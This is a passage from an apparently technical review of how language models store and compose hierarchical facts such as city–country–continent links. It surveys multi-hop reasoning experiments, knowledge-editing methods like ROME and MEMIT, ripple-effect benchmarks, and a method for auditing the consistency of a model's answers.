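The swap doesn't show how much each path contributes, because pushing the Texas features below zero and adding California may overpower the shortcut. Setting the Texas features to zero and adding nothing would be a better measure, since any remaining preference for "Austin" would have to come from elsewhere. Even then, some of it might come from information about Texas that the labelled features don't capture.

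One prompt also can't show how common this mechanism is. The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful examples to publish. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in a companion paper on the method that the substitute's output matches the original model's only about half the time.

### Is "Osaka is in Asia" composed or stored?

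None of these experiments traces a question about a continent. A shortcut seems more likely for continents than for state capitals, because there are only a few of them and text often connects large cities with them directly.

The bridge swap described earlier would replace Japan with France in the hidden state at "Osaka" and ask for the continent. On its own, it could mislead. The vectors for Japan and Asia probably overlap, so an edit that removes Japan may remove some of Asia too, and the answer could change even if the model never uses the country. A fuller experiment would make three replacements:

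| Replacement at "Osaka" | If the model goes through Japan | If it stores the continent with Osaka |
|---|---|---|
| Japan → France, Asia unchanged | Europe | Asia |
| Japan → China, Asia unchanged | Asia | Asia |
| Asia → Europe, Japan unchanged | Asia | Europe |

The layer where the edit starts also matters. Early layers might add Japan to Osaka's hidden state and then use Japan to add Asia before the model processes the question. If the researcher replaced Japan after that, the answer would remain Asia even though the model had used Japan to derive it. The edit should therefore start at the first layer where Japan becomes readable and continue through later layers.

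*When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on chains of invented facts. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same block of layers several times. The prompts gave a starting item and a list of relations, while the facts were stored in the weights. Probes could read the intermediate items in the order of the chain.

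The researchers replaced only the part of the hidden state that a probe used to identify an intermediate item. If the replacement came from a different item, the later items and the final answer changed to match. If it came from the same item reached through a different relation, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. For Osaka, the equivalent control would copy the Japan part of the hidden state from "Kyoto", which shouldn't change the continent.

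A simpler test, which needs no access to hidden states, is to ask a model which continent Cayenne is in. Cayenne is in South America, but it is also in France, because French Guiana is part of France. A model that looks up Cayenne's country and then the continent of France will place Cayenne in Europe. The same test works for smaller towns in French Guiana, whose continent a model is less likely to have memorised. Only the wrong answer is informative, because a model that outputs "South America" may have memorised the fact or may have looked up the continent of French Guiana instead of France.

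### Known links, wrong answers

Models often fail to combine facts they know. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that require combining two to four facts, and on each fact separately. The table includes only questions for which the model got every fact right when asked about each one separately.

| Links in the question | GPT-J answers correctly | Llama 3 8B answers correctly |
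|---|---|---|
| 2 | 233 of 531 (44%) | 609 of 1,029 (59%) |
| 3 | 133 of 499 (27%) | 330 of 807 (41%) |
| 4 | 42 of 220 (19%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* offers an explanation based on where a model stores each link. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 items. The training data included every fact on its own, along with 273,600 two-link questions and their answers. These questions used only 95% of the facts, which are called practised here because the model was trained to combine them. The other 5% are called unpractised.

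| First link | Second link | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect on new combinations | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model could retrieve the bridge entity even from a first link it had not practised. By layer 5, the entity was readable at the position of the first relation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the hidden state there with one for the same entity from a different single fact. As training went on, the model became more likely to answer correctly after the replacement, and its accuracy on new two-link questions rose at about the same time. The model had apparently learned to represent the entity the same way regardless of how it retrieved that entity.

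The model had trouble with the second link. To combine "Osaka is in Japan" and "Japan is in Asia" in one pass, it has to retrieve Japan in its lower layers and then use "Japan is in Asia" in its upper layers. But when it learns "Japan is in Asia" as a single fact, its lower layers retrieve Asia and its upper layers only pass the answer on. The upper layers then have no way to get from Japan to Asia.

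In line with this, a single matrix could predict the final hidden state from the layer 5 hidden state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-link questions. Training the upper layers further on unpractised facts, presented as hidden states instead of words, substantially improved the results.

The looped model passes its hidden states through the same four layers twice, so a fact it uses on the first pass is also available on the second. Looping also helped with natural-language facts from Wikidata, a public database. When the second link was unpractised, accuracy was 74–79% if the first link was practised and 62–66% if it wasn't.

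If large models behave like the small ordinary one, a model that learns which country a new city is in should also be able to give the city's continent, since only the link from city to country is new. A model that learns a new continent for a country would not apply the change to the country's cities, which matters for knowledge edits. However, large models have many more layers, and their training text may well repeat a fact in enough settings to place it in both lower and upper layers.

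### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model follows links one at a time, Japan should become readable before Asia. Liu and colleagues tested this order on the questions their models answered correctly. They copied a hidden state into a separate prompt instructing the model to describe something and checked which items in the chain appeared in the description.

In two-link questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected. For Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at the subject's last token at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the prompt's last token at layer 10.1. In four-link questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. At the prompt's last token alone, the items became readable in reverse order, with average layers of 19.4, 13.2, 6.1 and 4.2 for the first to the fourth item.

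These averages call for some caution because each includes only the questions for which an item became readable, and that set differs between items. Early hidden states also produce noisy descriptions. The researchers filtered out suspicious descriptions and still found the reversal in Llama's four-link questions.

The researchers suggest that the wording of a long question makes some answers likely before the model has worked through the links. For example, a question that ends by asking for a continent makes the names of continents more likely from the start. To test whether the model uses this early information, they replaced individual hidden states with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, early layers at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered much more. An answer can therefore be readable early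 without having much effect, at least in Llama, the stronger model. The finding shows that answers don't have to become readable in a strict order, but it doesn't show that Llama skips the links.

### Heads that carry the bridge entity

After a model has retrieved Japan, attention must carry that information to where the model needs it. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that do this in two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They built 82,020 two-link questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, such as one asking for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country.

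To rule out shortcuts, they kept a question only if the model could recall both links and answered two incomplete versions of the question incorrectly. One version left out the starting item, and the other left out the first relation, as in "the capital of Rod Laver". Llama answered 35% of the remaining English questions correctly and Qwen 41%, without writing out any steps.

This filter would not work for containment. Containment is transitive, so leaving the first relation out of "the continent of the country containing Osaka" gives "the continent of Osaka", a sensible question with the same answer. The shortcut is a useful fact, and the filter would remove the chains on which a model is most accurate.

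To find the heads, Kim and colleagues scored each one by how much more important it was when the model had to infer the bridge entity than when the question named it. They then kept the heads whose removal made correct answers less likely. This left 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's that worked across all five languages, plus separate sets for individual languages.

The researchers disabled the shared heads by replacing the heads' outputs with average values. In Llama, this reduced the typical probability of the correct answer by a factor of five to eight, depending on the language, and in Qwen by a factor of two to three. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

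They also doubled the output of the shared heads on questions the model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37–52% of the errors in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, compared with averages of 10% and 5% for random heads. Some failures therefore seem to come from weak use of the bridge entity rather than from missing facts.

The evidence that these heads carry the *bridge entity* is less direct than the evidence that they matter. The researchers checked for the bridge entity only with the language-specific heads, and they read it from the whole layer's hidden state, not from the head's own output. The score also ranks heads in nearly the same order as their plain importance on two-link questions does (correlation 0.96), so some of the shared heads may do something else that such questions need.

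The questions use 29 relations. These include employment, which is a form of membership, but none links a city to its country, a part to its whole, or a thing to its category. The same heads may well carry information about containers too, but the study doesn't test this.

### Hierarchies stated in the prompt

A prompt can also state a hierarchy, such as "a dax is in a wug and a wug is in a blicket." The model then has to find the right sentences instead of retrieving facts from its weights. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of four facts, such as who eats what, and compared their hidden states when the question switched from one fact to another. The change in hidden states depended mainly on the order of the facts in the prompt, not on the names.

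Zhou averaged the change for each such switch over many lists, then added the average to the hidden state for a question about a new list. Qwen2.5-7B then answered from the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 36%. Adding random directions instead almost never worked. The study doesn't cover chains, but it suggests that a model may find a stated link by its position in the text rather than by the item's place in the hierarchy.

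Language models can also struggle to combine links stated in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they can fail on simple arguments of the form "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal". These failures may come from difficulty finding the right sentences, so they are weak evidence about how models store the link between Osaka and Japan.

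### Answers laid out in the subject's vector

For a single link, geometry and retrieval may be two parts of one process. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a model that stores the answers to several questions about an item in the item's own vector. With $R$ relations, the vector for item $x$ is

$$\mathbf{s}_x = \sum_{r=1}^{R} P_r\,\mathbf{a}_{g_r(x)}$$

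Here $g_r(x)$ is the answer for relation $r$, $\mathbf{a}$ is that answer's vector, and $P_r$ puts the vector in a part of $\mathbf{s}_x$ reserved for $r$. For example, Osaka's vector might have Japan in one part and the Japanese language in another. A small feed-forward layer only has to keep the part for the relation in the question and discard the rest, so it doesn't need to store any facts about Osaka.

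The researchers prove that $6R\log N + 1$ numbers per vector are enough for $N$ items, so the vector size grows slowly, with the logarithm of $N$. When item vectors are random and fixed, the weights have to store every fact, so they must grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

Training small models produced much the same solution. With 4,096 items and 16 relations, a model that could learn its item vectors memorised every fact with 128 numbers per vector, while a model with fixed random vectors needed 512. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the trained model, invented new facts and wrote them into new item vectors. The frozen feed-forward layer answered many questions about the new facts, which it could not have done if it had stored the old facts itself.

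Models whose vectors were too small also made errors that fit the theory. With 48 numbers per vector, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same item, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. A similar error would be answering "Japanese" when asked which country Osaka is in.

For large language models, the only evidence is that probes can recover the answers from hidden states. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden states of each fact's subject in five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. On facts from an independent dataset, the probes ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time in the three models tested, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The probes worked best in the later-middle layers.

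This fits what Geva and colleagues found. Feed-forward layers retrieve facts about Osaka from the weights and add them to its hidden state, where each answer lies along directions that a linear map can extract. Attention or a later feed-forward layer then selects the answer to the question. Because retrieval produces these directions, a successful linear map from cities to countries isn't evidence against retrieval.

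With two links, a model can still either compose the answer or store it. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a model answering in one pass can use a large look-up table at each step, or it can store in the item's vector every answer $k$ links away. With $R$ relations, each item has $R^k$ such answers. Twenty relations give 400 two-link answers and 8,000 three-link answers, and the number soon becomes too large. Writing out the intermediate steps avoids the problem, because the model can start a new look-up from "Japan" once it has written the word. In their experiments, small models that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect on chains of four links with 16 relations.

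A containment hierarchy is a special case because it repeats one relation. Osaka has only three containers in the chain used here, and a model can treat them as the answers to three separate questions, so $R$ is 3. For the 27,971 cities in Sakata and colleagues' data, the formula gives fewer than 300 numbers per vector, compared with the 4,096 in a hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B. On this theory, storing Asia with Osaka would take little space, but storing the answers to every mixed question like the one about Dallas would take much more, so it would make sense for a model to compose those answers instead.

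Such a layout would be geometric but would not represent the hierarchy as a structure, because nothing in the formula requires the part for the continent to agree with the part for the country. Osaka's vector could contain Japan and Europe, and the feed-forward layer would read out both equally well, just as the frozen layer did with facts invented at random. In this respect, the layout is the list model from earlier, with the list stored in Osaka's vector. Transitivity would hold automatically only if the part that encodes Japan itself contained Asia, as "mammal" contains "animal" in Park and colleagues' theory, or if the model got to Asia through Japan.

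## Inherited properties and consistent edits

Suppose a prompt describes dogs as "daxable", an invented property. A model that uses the kind-of relation should conclude that corgis are daxable because corgis are dogs. Another model could reach the same answer because corgis resemble other dogs, without using the category. People seem to use both category and resemblance. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, although they agree that both are birds.

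Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tried to separate the two explanations in four open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They asked about 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members, and about as many pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members were similar to the category, such as bees and gazelles for "bird", and half were dissimilar, such as cabinets.

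The researchers measured similarity in two ways, using word-meaning vectors computed from text and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. The two measures produced different outsiders, so each has its own score. An answer is right if the model prefers "yes" for members and "no" for outsiders, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Right answers: text measure | Right answers: human measure | Correlation of "yes" with similarity: text | Correlation: human |
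|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The correlations overstate the role of resemblance. Members tend to be similar to their category, and the design makes half of the non-members very dissimilar to it, so even a model that used only category membership would show a positive correlation. The human measure inflates the correlation further because it represents each category by the average of its members.

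Comparing members only with other members avoids the problem. On average, the models were more likely to answer "yes" for members that resemble the category than for those that don't, and the same was true among outsiders. But the average probability of "yes" was mostly above one half for both groups of members and mostly below one half for both groups of outsiders, though Llama 3 tended to answer "yes" for outsiders that resemble the category on the human measure of similarity. Category membership therefore seems to determine most answers, while resemblance affects how likely a "yes" is.

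### Where the category link sits

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the hidden state that encodes "a robin is a kind of bird". They ran a model on a question about birds and robins and on another about birds and orchids, and copied part of one hidden state into the other:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{orchid}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{orchid}} + QQ^\top(\mathbf{h}_{\text{robin}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{orchid}})$$

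The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The researchers trained $Q$ on 3,000 questions so that, after the copy, the model would answer "yes" if the question they copied from was about a true member and "no" otherwise. On new questions, the best copies gave the expected answer 80–90% of the time. They worked at the last token of the second noun ("robin"), from around layer 10. Copies at the first noun had little effect, as expected, because the model can't compare the two nouns until it has processed both. When the researchers trained the same method to produce two unrelated words instead of "yes" and "no", it did worse everywhere.

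Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the copies on the hard cases alone, which are members that don't resemble their category and outsiders that do. Scores fell by only 0.03 to 0.05 with the text measure, but by 0.17 or 0.18 with the human measure, to between 0.63 and 0.67. They conclude that category and resemblance are entangled in these models.

That may be right, but the test compares the model's answers with the correct ones, not with the answers the model gives without the edit. If the model represents a penguin as only weakly a bird, even a perfect copy of that representation will preserve the weakness. The drop could therefore come from a single graded signal for category membership, with no separate signal for resemblance.

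It is also unclear whether the copied part encodes a category link or just the answer. Both questions always concerned the same property, so the answer was "yes" exactly when robins were birds. Using two properties would separate these explanations. If birds are daxable and the question is whether robins have "feps", the answer is "no" although a robin is still a bird.

### A company changes hands

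When a link in a hierarchy changes, inherited properties can change too. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's spaceflight company, absorbed his AI company xAI, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. xAI had acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. A model trained before the merger needs a new link from xAI to SpaceX, and several of its other answers should change as a result.

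Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that follow from an edited fact the ripple effect of the edit. If Rome moved to France, for example, the Colosseum would be in France too, and people in Rome might speak a different language. An edit is consistent if it changes every answer that the new fact affects and leaves the others unchanged.

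| Question | Answer after the merger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What company is xAI part of? | SpaceX | This is the edit itself |
| What company ultimately owns X? | SpaceX | X belongs to xAI, and ownership passes up the chain |
| Does SpaceX have an AI business? | Yes | This is the same link in reverse |
| Who founded xAI, and when? | Musk, in March 2023 | The merger doesn't alter the past |
| Is xAI a spaceflight company? | No | A part doesn't take on the category of its whole |
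| Who employs xAI's staff? | It depends | See below |

xAI's founding date, which comes from Quartz, should not change even though SpaceX was founded in 2002. Some facts about SpaceX do carry over to xAI. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026), so public investors could own a stake in xAI from that day. A model that represented the ownership link structurally would infer this as soon as it learned of the listing, without a second edit about xAI.

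The edit should also apply when a question uses an entity's new name. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026. Questions about SpaceXAI should therefore get the same answers as questions about xAI.

Whether xAI's staff became SpaceX's depends on whether xAI became a subsidiary or a division. If it remained a subsidiary, a separate legal company that SpaceX owns, xAI could still employ its staff. If it became a division, SpaceX would employ them. "Part of" can describe either arrangement, so a benchmark that derived an answer from that phrase alone would be marking a guess as correct. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, described the deal as joining the ventures into one company. In May, Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist separately, according to Republic World's *Musk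 Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*. That favours the division reading, but only from the date the change took effect.

Other consequences don't follow from any rule, so a model has to learn them one by one. For example, a shareholder group wrote to the US securities regulator about an exodus of xAI co-founders after the deal, according to Bloomberg Government.

Invented edits, which most benchmarks use, are also ambiguous. If an edit puts Osaka in France, then either Osaka is in Europe or France has territory in Asia, and either change would restore consistency. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out the same problem for families. If an edit makes two people siblings, either one could take the other's father.

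### What a weight edit does

Many editing methods rewrite part of a feed-forward layer, and most of them follow ROME (rank-one model editing, 2022). *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) explains that the layer's second matrix, $W$, turns a key vector $\mathbf{k}$ into a value vector $\mathbf{v}$, which the layer adds to the hidden state. At the last token of "xAI", the key mainly identifies xAI and the value carries facts about it.

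To make the edit, the method first records the key for "xAI", averaged over several different preceding texts. It then searches for a new value $\mathbf{v}^*$ that makes the model continue "xAI is part of" with "SpaceX". Finally, it adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ so that the old key produces the new value:

$$(W+\Delta)\,\mathbf{k} = \mathbf{v}^*, \qquad \Delta = \frac{(\mathbf{v}^*-W\mathbf{k})\,\mathbf{u}^\top}{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{k}}$$

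Any vector $\mathbf{u}$ that isn't perpendicular to $\mathbf{k}$ would satisfy the first equation. ROME picks the $\mathbf{u}$ that disturbs the keys of ordinary text as little as possible. For any other key $\mathbf{k}'$, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathbf{k}' = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{k}'}{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{k}}\,(\mathbf{v}^*-W\mathbf{k})$$

Every other input therefore receives the same change, scaled by how much its key overlaps with xAI's. If the ratio for the social network X is 0.05, X receives a twentieth of the change, which is probably too little to alter any answer. If the model stores the owner of X separately, it will still give the old answer.

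The model might instead go from X to xAI, then to SpaceX. Even then, the edit works only if the model makes the second step in the edited layer. In Llama 2 7B, researchers usually apply ROME at layer 5 of 32. If the model retrieves xAI as a bridge entity after layer 5, it has already passed the layer that holds the new fact. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in their small model, which could not use a fact as the second step if it had learned that fact only in isolation.

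An edit may also fail to update other facts about the edited item. As with the bridge swap, replacing Japan with France in the hidden state at "Osaka" changes the continent the model assigns to Osaka only if later layers compute the continent from the country.

The edit can also change facts it should leave alone. In "xAI was founded by", the hidden state at "xAI" can't depend on the words that follow, so the edit adds the vector for SpaceX there too. When the question comes first, as in "the founder of xAI is", the key can differ a little, but averaging over preceding texts is meant to make the edit work in both cases. The model's answer about xAI's founder stays the same only if later layers don't use the added vector to produce it.

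### Tests of this account

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, traced which parts of two older models contribute to the new answer after a successful edit. Attention in the middle and later layers contributed most, whether the new fact was edited into the weights or stated in the prompt. This fits the recall circuit, in which attention extracts a fact that earlier layers have added to the subject's representation.

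They also tested two-step questions. After ROME edits to Llama 2 7B, the model gave the new fact 99% of the time. It correctly answered 20% of questions that start from the edited item and go one link further, such as the founding year of xAI's parent company. It answered only 4% when the edited item was the unstated middle step, as in the parent company of the maker of Grok. The account above predicts a low score here, because the name "xAI" never appears and its key may not arise in the edited layer. With their own method, which alters hidden states in layers 13 to 31 while the model runs, the model correctly answered 25% of these questions but only 7% of those that start from the edited item.

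Other results fit the separate-storage explanation less well. Cohen and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of question for ROME on GPT-2 (37.9% and 37.7%, averaged over three sets of edits). They also examined 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. If the related facts were still intact elsewhere in the weights, the model should have kept giving the old answers, but it did so in only 20.5% of the failures. In 45% it produced something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. Separate storage therefore can't be the whole explanation, and edits also seem to damage what the model can retrieve about the subject.

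### TAXI

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) tested the kind-of relation directly with a benchmark called *TAXI*. They made 976 edits to Llama 2 7B that each moved something into a new category, such as a cobra into the dogs. They then asked multiple-choice questions about properties that the edit had not mentioned. After the cobra edit, for example, the model should answer that a cobra barks and plays fetch. They compared ordinary further training (fine-tuning), ROME, and an instruction in the prompt to imagine that the new category was true, and they also gave the task to 19 people.

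| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category accepted | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
| Properties that should change | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Properties that should stay | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Random choice would score about 0.25. Fine-tuning taught the model the new category almost perfectly and moved its properties no better than chance.

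ROME's overall score of 0.43 is lower than the prompt's partly because 22% of its edits failed. If the model scored 0.14 on those cases, as it did before editing, the successful edits must have scored about 0.51, since $0.78 \times 0.51 + 0.22 \times 0.14 \approx 0.43$. On this estimate, ROME's successful edits spread about as well as the explicit instruction in the prompt.

When the prompt stated the new category and no weights were changed, Llama 2 7B still chose the right property less than half the time. Much of the failure therefore comes from the model's difficulty in reasoning from a category to its properties, rather than from weight editing in particular. Rodriguez and colleagues raise a related objection, that TAXI assumes inheritance by category alone. If resemblance also matters, a model will tend to give a dog's properties to a Labrador that the prompt calls a cow, because the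 Labrador still resembles a dog in every other respect.

Rare subjects were easier to edit than familiar ones (0.45 versus 0.40 for ROME). The difference is small, but one would expect it if models store more separate facts about familiar things. A current model would probably do much better with the prompt, especially if it could reason before answering.

### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits benchmark covers a wider range of relations, including location, which it treats as transitive. It tests whether facts that follow logically from an edit have changed, whether the model can answer two-step questions correctly, whether the edit holds under the subject's other names, and whether other facts about the subject remain unchanged. In the original tests, stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. After edits with ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for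 randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

The ranking of methods varies between studies. Cao, Wang and Schütze gave Llama 2 7B the fact and some worked examples in the prompt, and found that it correctly answered 6% of the first kind of two-step question and none of the second. They used a different prompt and selection of edits, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

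Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures for five weight-editing methods applied to GPT-J, in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. The second column gives the share of facts that should have changed and did. The third gives the share that should have stayed the same, but that the model got right before the edit and wrong after it.

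| Method | Wanted changes | Unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60% | 66% |
| MEMIT | 58% | 66% |
| PMET | 59% | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | 67% | 71% |
| GLAME | 68% | 54% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

On average, then, an edit altered facts it should have left alone about as often as it altered facts it should have changed. Someone who used one of these methods to update GPT-J about a merger could expect the model to lose much of its other information about the company.

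AlphaEdit's score reflects a limit in how it protects existing knowledge. The method makes $\Delta\mathbf{k}'$ zero for a large sample of other keys, but this can't help with other facts about the same subject, because their keys are nearly the same as the edited fact's key. If the method also protected the edited fact's key, it could not make the edit.

Huang and colleagues found that unwanted changes became more common as the keys of the facts to preserve got closer to the edited fact's key, as the equation predicts. Wanted changes also became more common at first, but then less common as the keys got closer still. These are only correlations, but they suggest a dilemma for editing hierarchies, because the overlap that helps an edit reach related facts can also change facts that should be preserved. Osaka and Kyoto probably have similar keys, so an edit to Osaka's location could make the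 model place Kyoto in France too.

### Deriving the implied edits by rule

If an edit doesn't spread, one can work out its consequences first and write them all into the model, as ChainEdit does. Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for relations that can often be inferred from a chain of other relations. For example, a person's nationality is usually the country of their birth city. They turned these patterns into rules, prompted the language model to rate how generally each one holds, and kept those rated "true" or "usually true". When an edit matches a rule, ChainEdit queries the model for the missing fact, such as the continent of France, and then writes the original fact and the derived one together.

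One of the rules is that a place is on the same continent as its country. The model rated it "usually true", which is about right, since it fails for Cayenne, a French city in South America.

With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once, ChainEdit raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the logical consequences of edits from 18.6% to 58.7%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above, which come from a different model and set of facts. The researchers had also mined rules specifically for the relations in RippleEdits. Two-step questions, which the rules mostly don't cover, improved only from 34.3% to 37.4%.

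In another test, they put the missing middle fact in the question itself, so the model only had to combine it with the edited fact. Llama 3 8B, edited with a variant of MEMIT and without derived edits, still got only 33.1% of the logical consequences right.

Writing several facts about one subject creates a conflict because the facts share a key, and a matrix can't turn one key into two different values. A single value has to encode both Osaka's new country and its new continent. MEMIT's basic success rate fell from 99.8% to 90.0% when ChainEdit added the derived facts, and a variant designed for edits that share a subject raised it to 98.2%.

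Keys that are merely close cause a milder version of this. If the edited matrix $W'$ turns $\mathbf{k}_i$ into $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$ into $\mathbf{v}_j$, then

$$\lVert\mathbf{v}_i-\mathbf{v}_j\rVert = \lVert W'(\mathbf{k}_i-\mathbf{k}_j)\rVert \le \lVert W'\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{k}_i-\mathbf{k}_j\rVert$$

Giving two similar keys very different values requires a large matrix, which disturbs everything else. Huang and colleagues built a method, JNO, that sets all the values together. It penalises both different values for similar keys and large changes near facts that should stay the same. It also rejects about 4% of edits as too risky.

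On Llama 3 8B, JNO got 72.1% of logical consequences right, against 63.1% for the next best method, and 58.2% of two-step questions, against 49.3%. It also preserved more of the other facts about the subject (72.4% against 58.7%). All the methods received the derived facts as well as the original edit, so the scores measure how well a method can write a group of related facts into the model without conflict. They are not evidence that the model infers the derived facts from the edit.

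The number of derived facts is a problem in a hierarchy because an edit to a country affects every city below it, while an edit to a city affects only the few containers above it. In Sakata and colleagues' data, 263 country-level entries have 27,971 cities beneath them, or about 106 each. Moving one country to another continent would take about 106 further edits for its cities alone. Derived facts also go out of date. If SpaceX itself changed hands, someone would have to run the rules again, because the hierarchy is in the editor's rules and the model stores "X belongs to SpaceX" as one more separate fact.

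### Using the geometry

None of these methods uses the geometry of parents and children. JNO uses distances between keys, regardless of what the facts are about. SUIT, the method of Park, Kim and Jo, comes closer, because it assumes that separate directions encode separate features. It collects the keys of 10,000 different subjects, finds the directions they have most in common, and removes those directions from the key before editing. It then limits the change in the hidden state to two directions, one that favours the new answer and one that favours the old.

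SUIT mainly helps keep an edit from changing other facts about the subject. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3 8B, it preserved 58.2% of those facts, against 55.7% for AlphaEdit. It also got 61.6% of the logical consequences right, against 60.5%, but both methods had received the derived facts, so these figures provide little evidence about whether an edit spreads to its consequences.

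Concept vectors suggest a different way to choose the new value. In the theory of Park, Choe and colleagues, the vector for a narrow category contains the vectors for all the broader ones above it. If countries worked in the same way, adding the difference between France and Japan to Osaka's value would also replace Asia with Europe. If they didn't, the editor could add the second difference explicitly:

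$$\mathbf{v}^* = \mathbf{v} + \beta\big[(\mathbf{c}_{\text{France}}-\mathbf{c}_{\text{Japan}}) + (\mathbf{c}_{\text{Europe}}-\mathbf{c}_{\text{Asia}})\big]$$

Here each $\mathbf{c}$ is a concept vector and $\beta$ sets the size of the change. Sakata and colleagues used only the first difference in their temporary interventions, and they didn't check the continent. Trying the edit with and without the second difference would show whether the model's vector for a country includes its continent.

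The overlap between keys determines which items an edit reaches, so a better value wouldn't help with the items below the edited one. To move all of Japan's cities, an editor would have to point $\mathbf{u}$ along a direction that their keys share and the keys of other places lack. A single rank-one change could then shift the whole branch. SUIT removes shared directions because they let an edit reach other subjects, whereas this proposal would use them deliberately to do so. It would fail if the keys of Japanese cities had no such direction, or if the keys of Japanese companies and people shared it.

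The copying experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues comes closest to showing that such edits could also change inherited properties. Changing a small part of the hidden state made a model extend a property to something it had previously excluded. But the prompt stated that property, and the change lasted for one question. A permanent edit would have to do the same for properties that the model retrieves from its weights.

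## Auditing what a model believes about a hierarchy

A structured belief is a set of judgements that should be consistent with each other, such as a model's answers about Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. An audit tests whether those answers obey the rules of the relation and whether they match a probe's readings of the hidden states. An audit is needed after an edit that moves Osaka to France, to check whether the model's other answers have changed too, but it is also useful for a model that nobody has edited.

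The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar standard, under which a model must not contradict itself, a knowledge base or the rules of logic. It also suggests that one could verify a consistent model's correctness without complicated benchmarks. This seems too strong, because a model that always placed Osaka in France and Europe would be consistent but wrong.

### Twelve questions about Osaka

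Four places give twelve questions of the form "Is x in y?" Suppose a model gives these answers:

| | in Osaka? | in Japan? | in Eastern Asia? | in Asia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | – | yes | no | yes |
| Japan | no | – | yes | yes |
| Eastern Asia | no | yes | – | yes |
| Asia | no | no | no | – |

Ten of the answers are right. Antisymmetry fails for one of the six pairs, because the model accepts both that Japan is in Eastern Asia and that Eastern Asia is in Japan. To test transitivity, the auditor finds every case in which the model accepts both "x is in y" and "y is in z", and checks whether it also accepts "x is in z". One of the four cases fails, because the model accepts that Osaka is in Japan and that Japan is in Eastern Asia, but denies that Osaka is in Eastern Asia.

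The auditor should report the number of cases as well as the number of breaches, because a model that answered "no" to everything would never accept two links and so would have no breaches. A model that answered "yes" to everything would pass every transitivity test but fail all six antisymmetry tests.

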